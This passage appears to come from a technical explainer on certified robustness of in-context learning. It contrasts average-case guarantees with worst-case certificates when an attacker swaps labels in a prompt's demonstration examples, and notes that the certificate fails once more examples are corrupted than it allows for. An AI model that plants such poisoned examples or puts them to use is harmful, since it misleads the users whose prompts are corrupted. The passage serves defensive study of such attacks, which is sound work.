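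An average guarantee does not imply a worst-case certificate, or vice versa. In the opening example, the average guarantee holds even though corrupted prompts lose 60 points, and an attacker may have chosen which users receive them. A system that always answered POS would have a perfect worst-case certificate, because no change to the examples could alter its answer, but it would misclassify every negative review.

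The certificate also no longer holds when an attacker controls more examples than it allows for. If all eight labels in the magazine's prompt are swapped, every group in the vote contains only false labels. The groups may all agree on the wrong answer, and a certificate for one or two changes then shows only that those changes would not alter it. The certificate is more useful than the average to an operator who fears a few planted examples in a large, mostly clean pool, but less useful to one who expects ordinary mistakes at a known rate.
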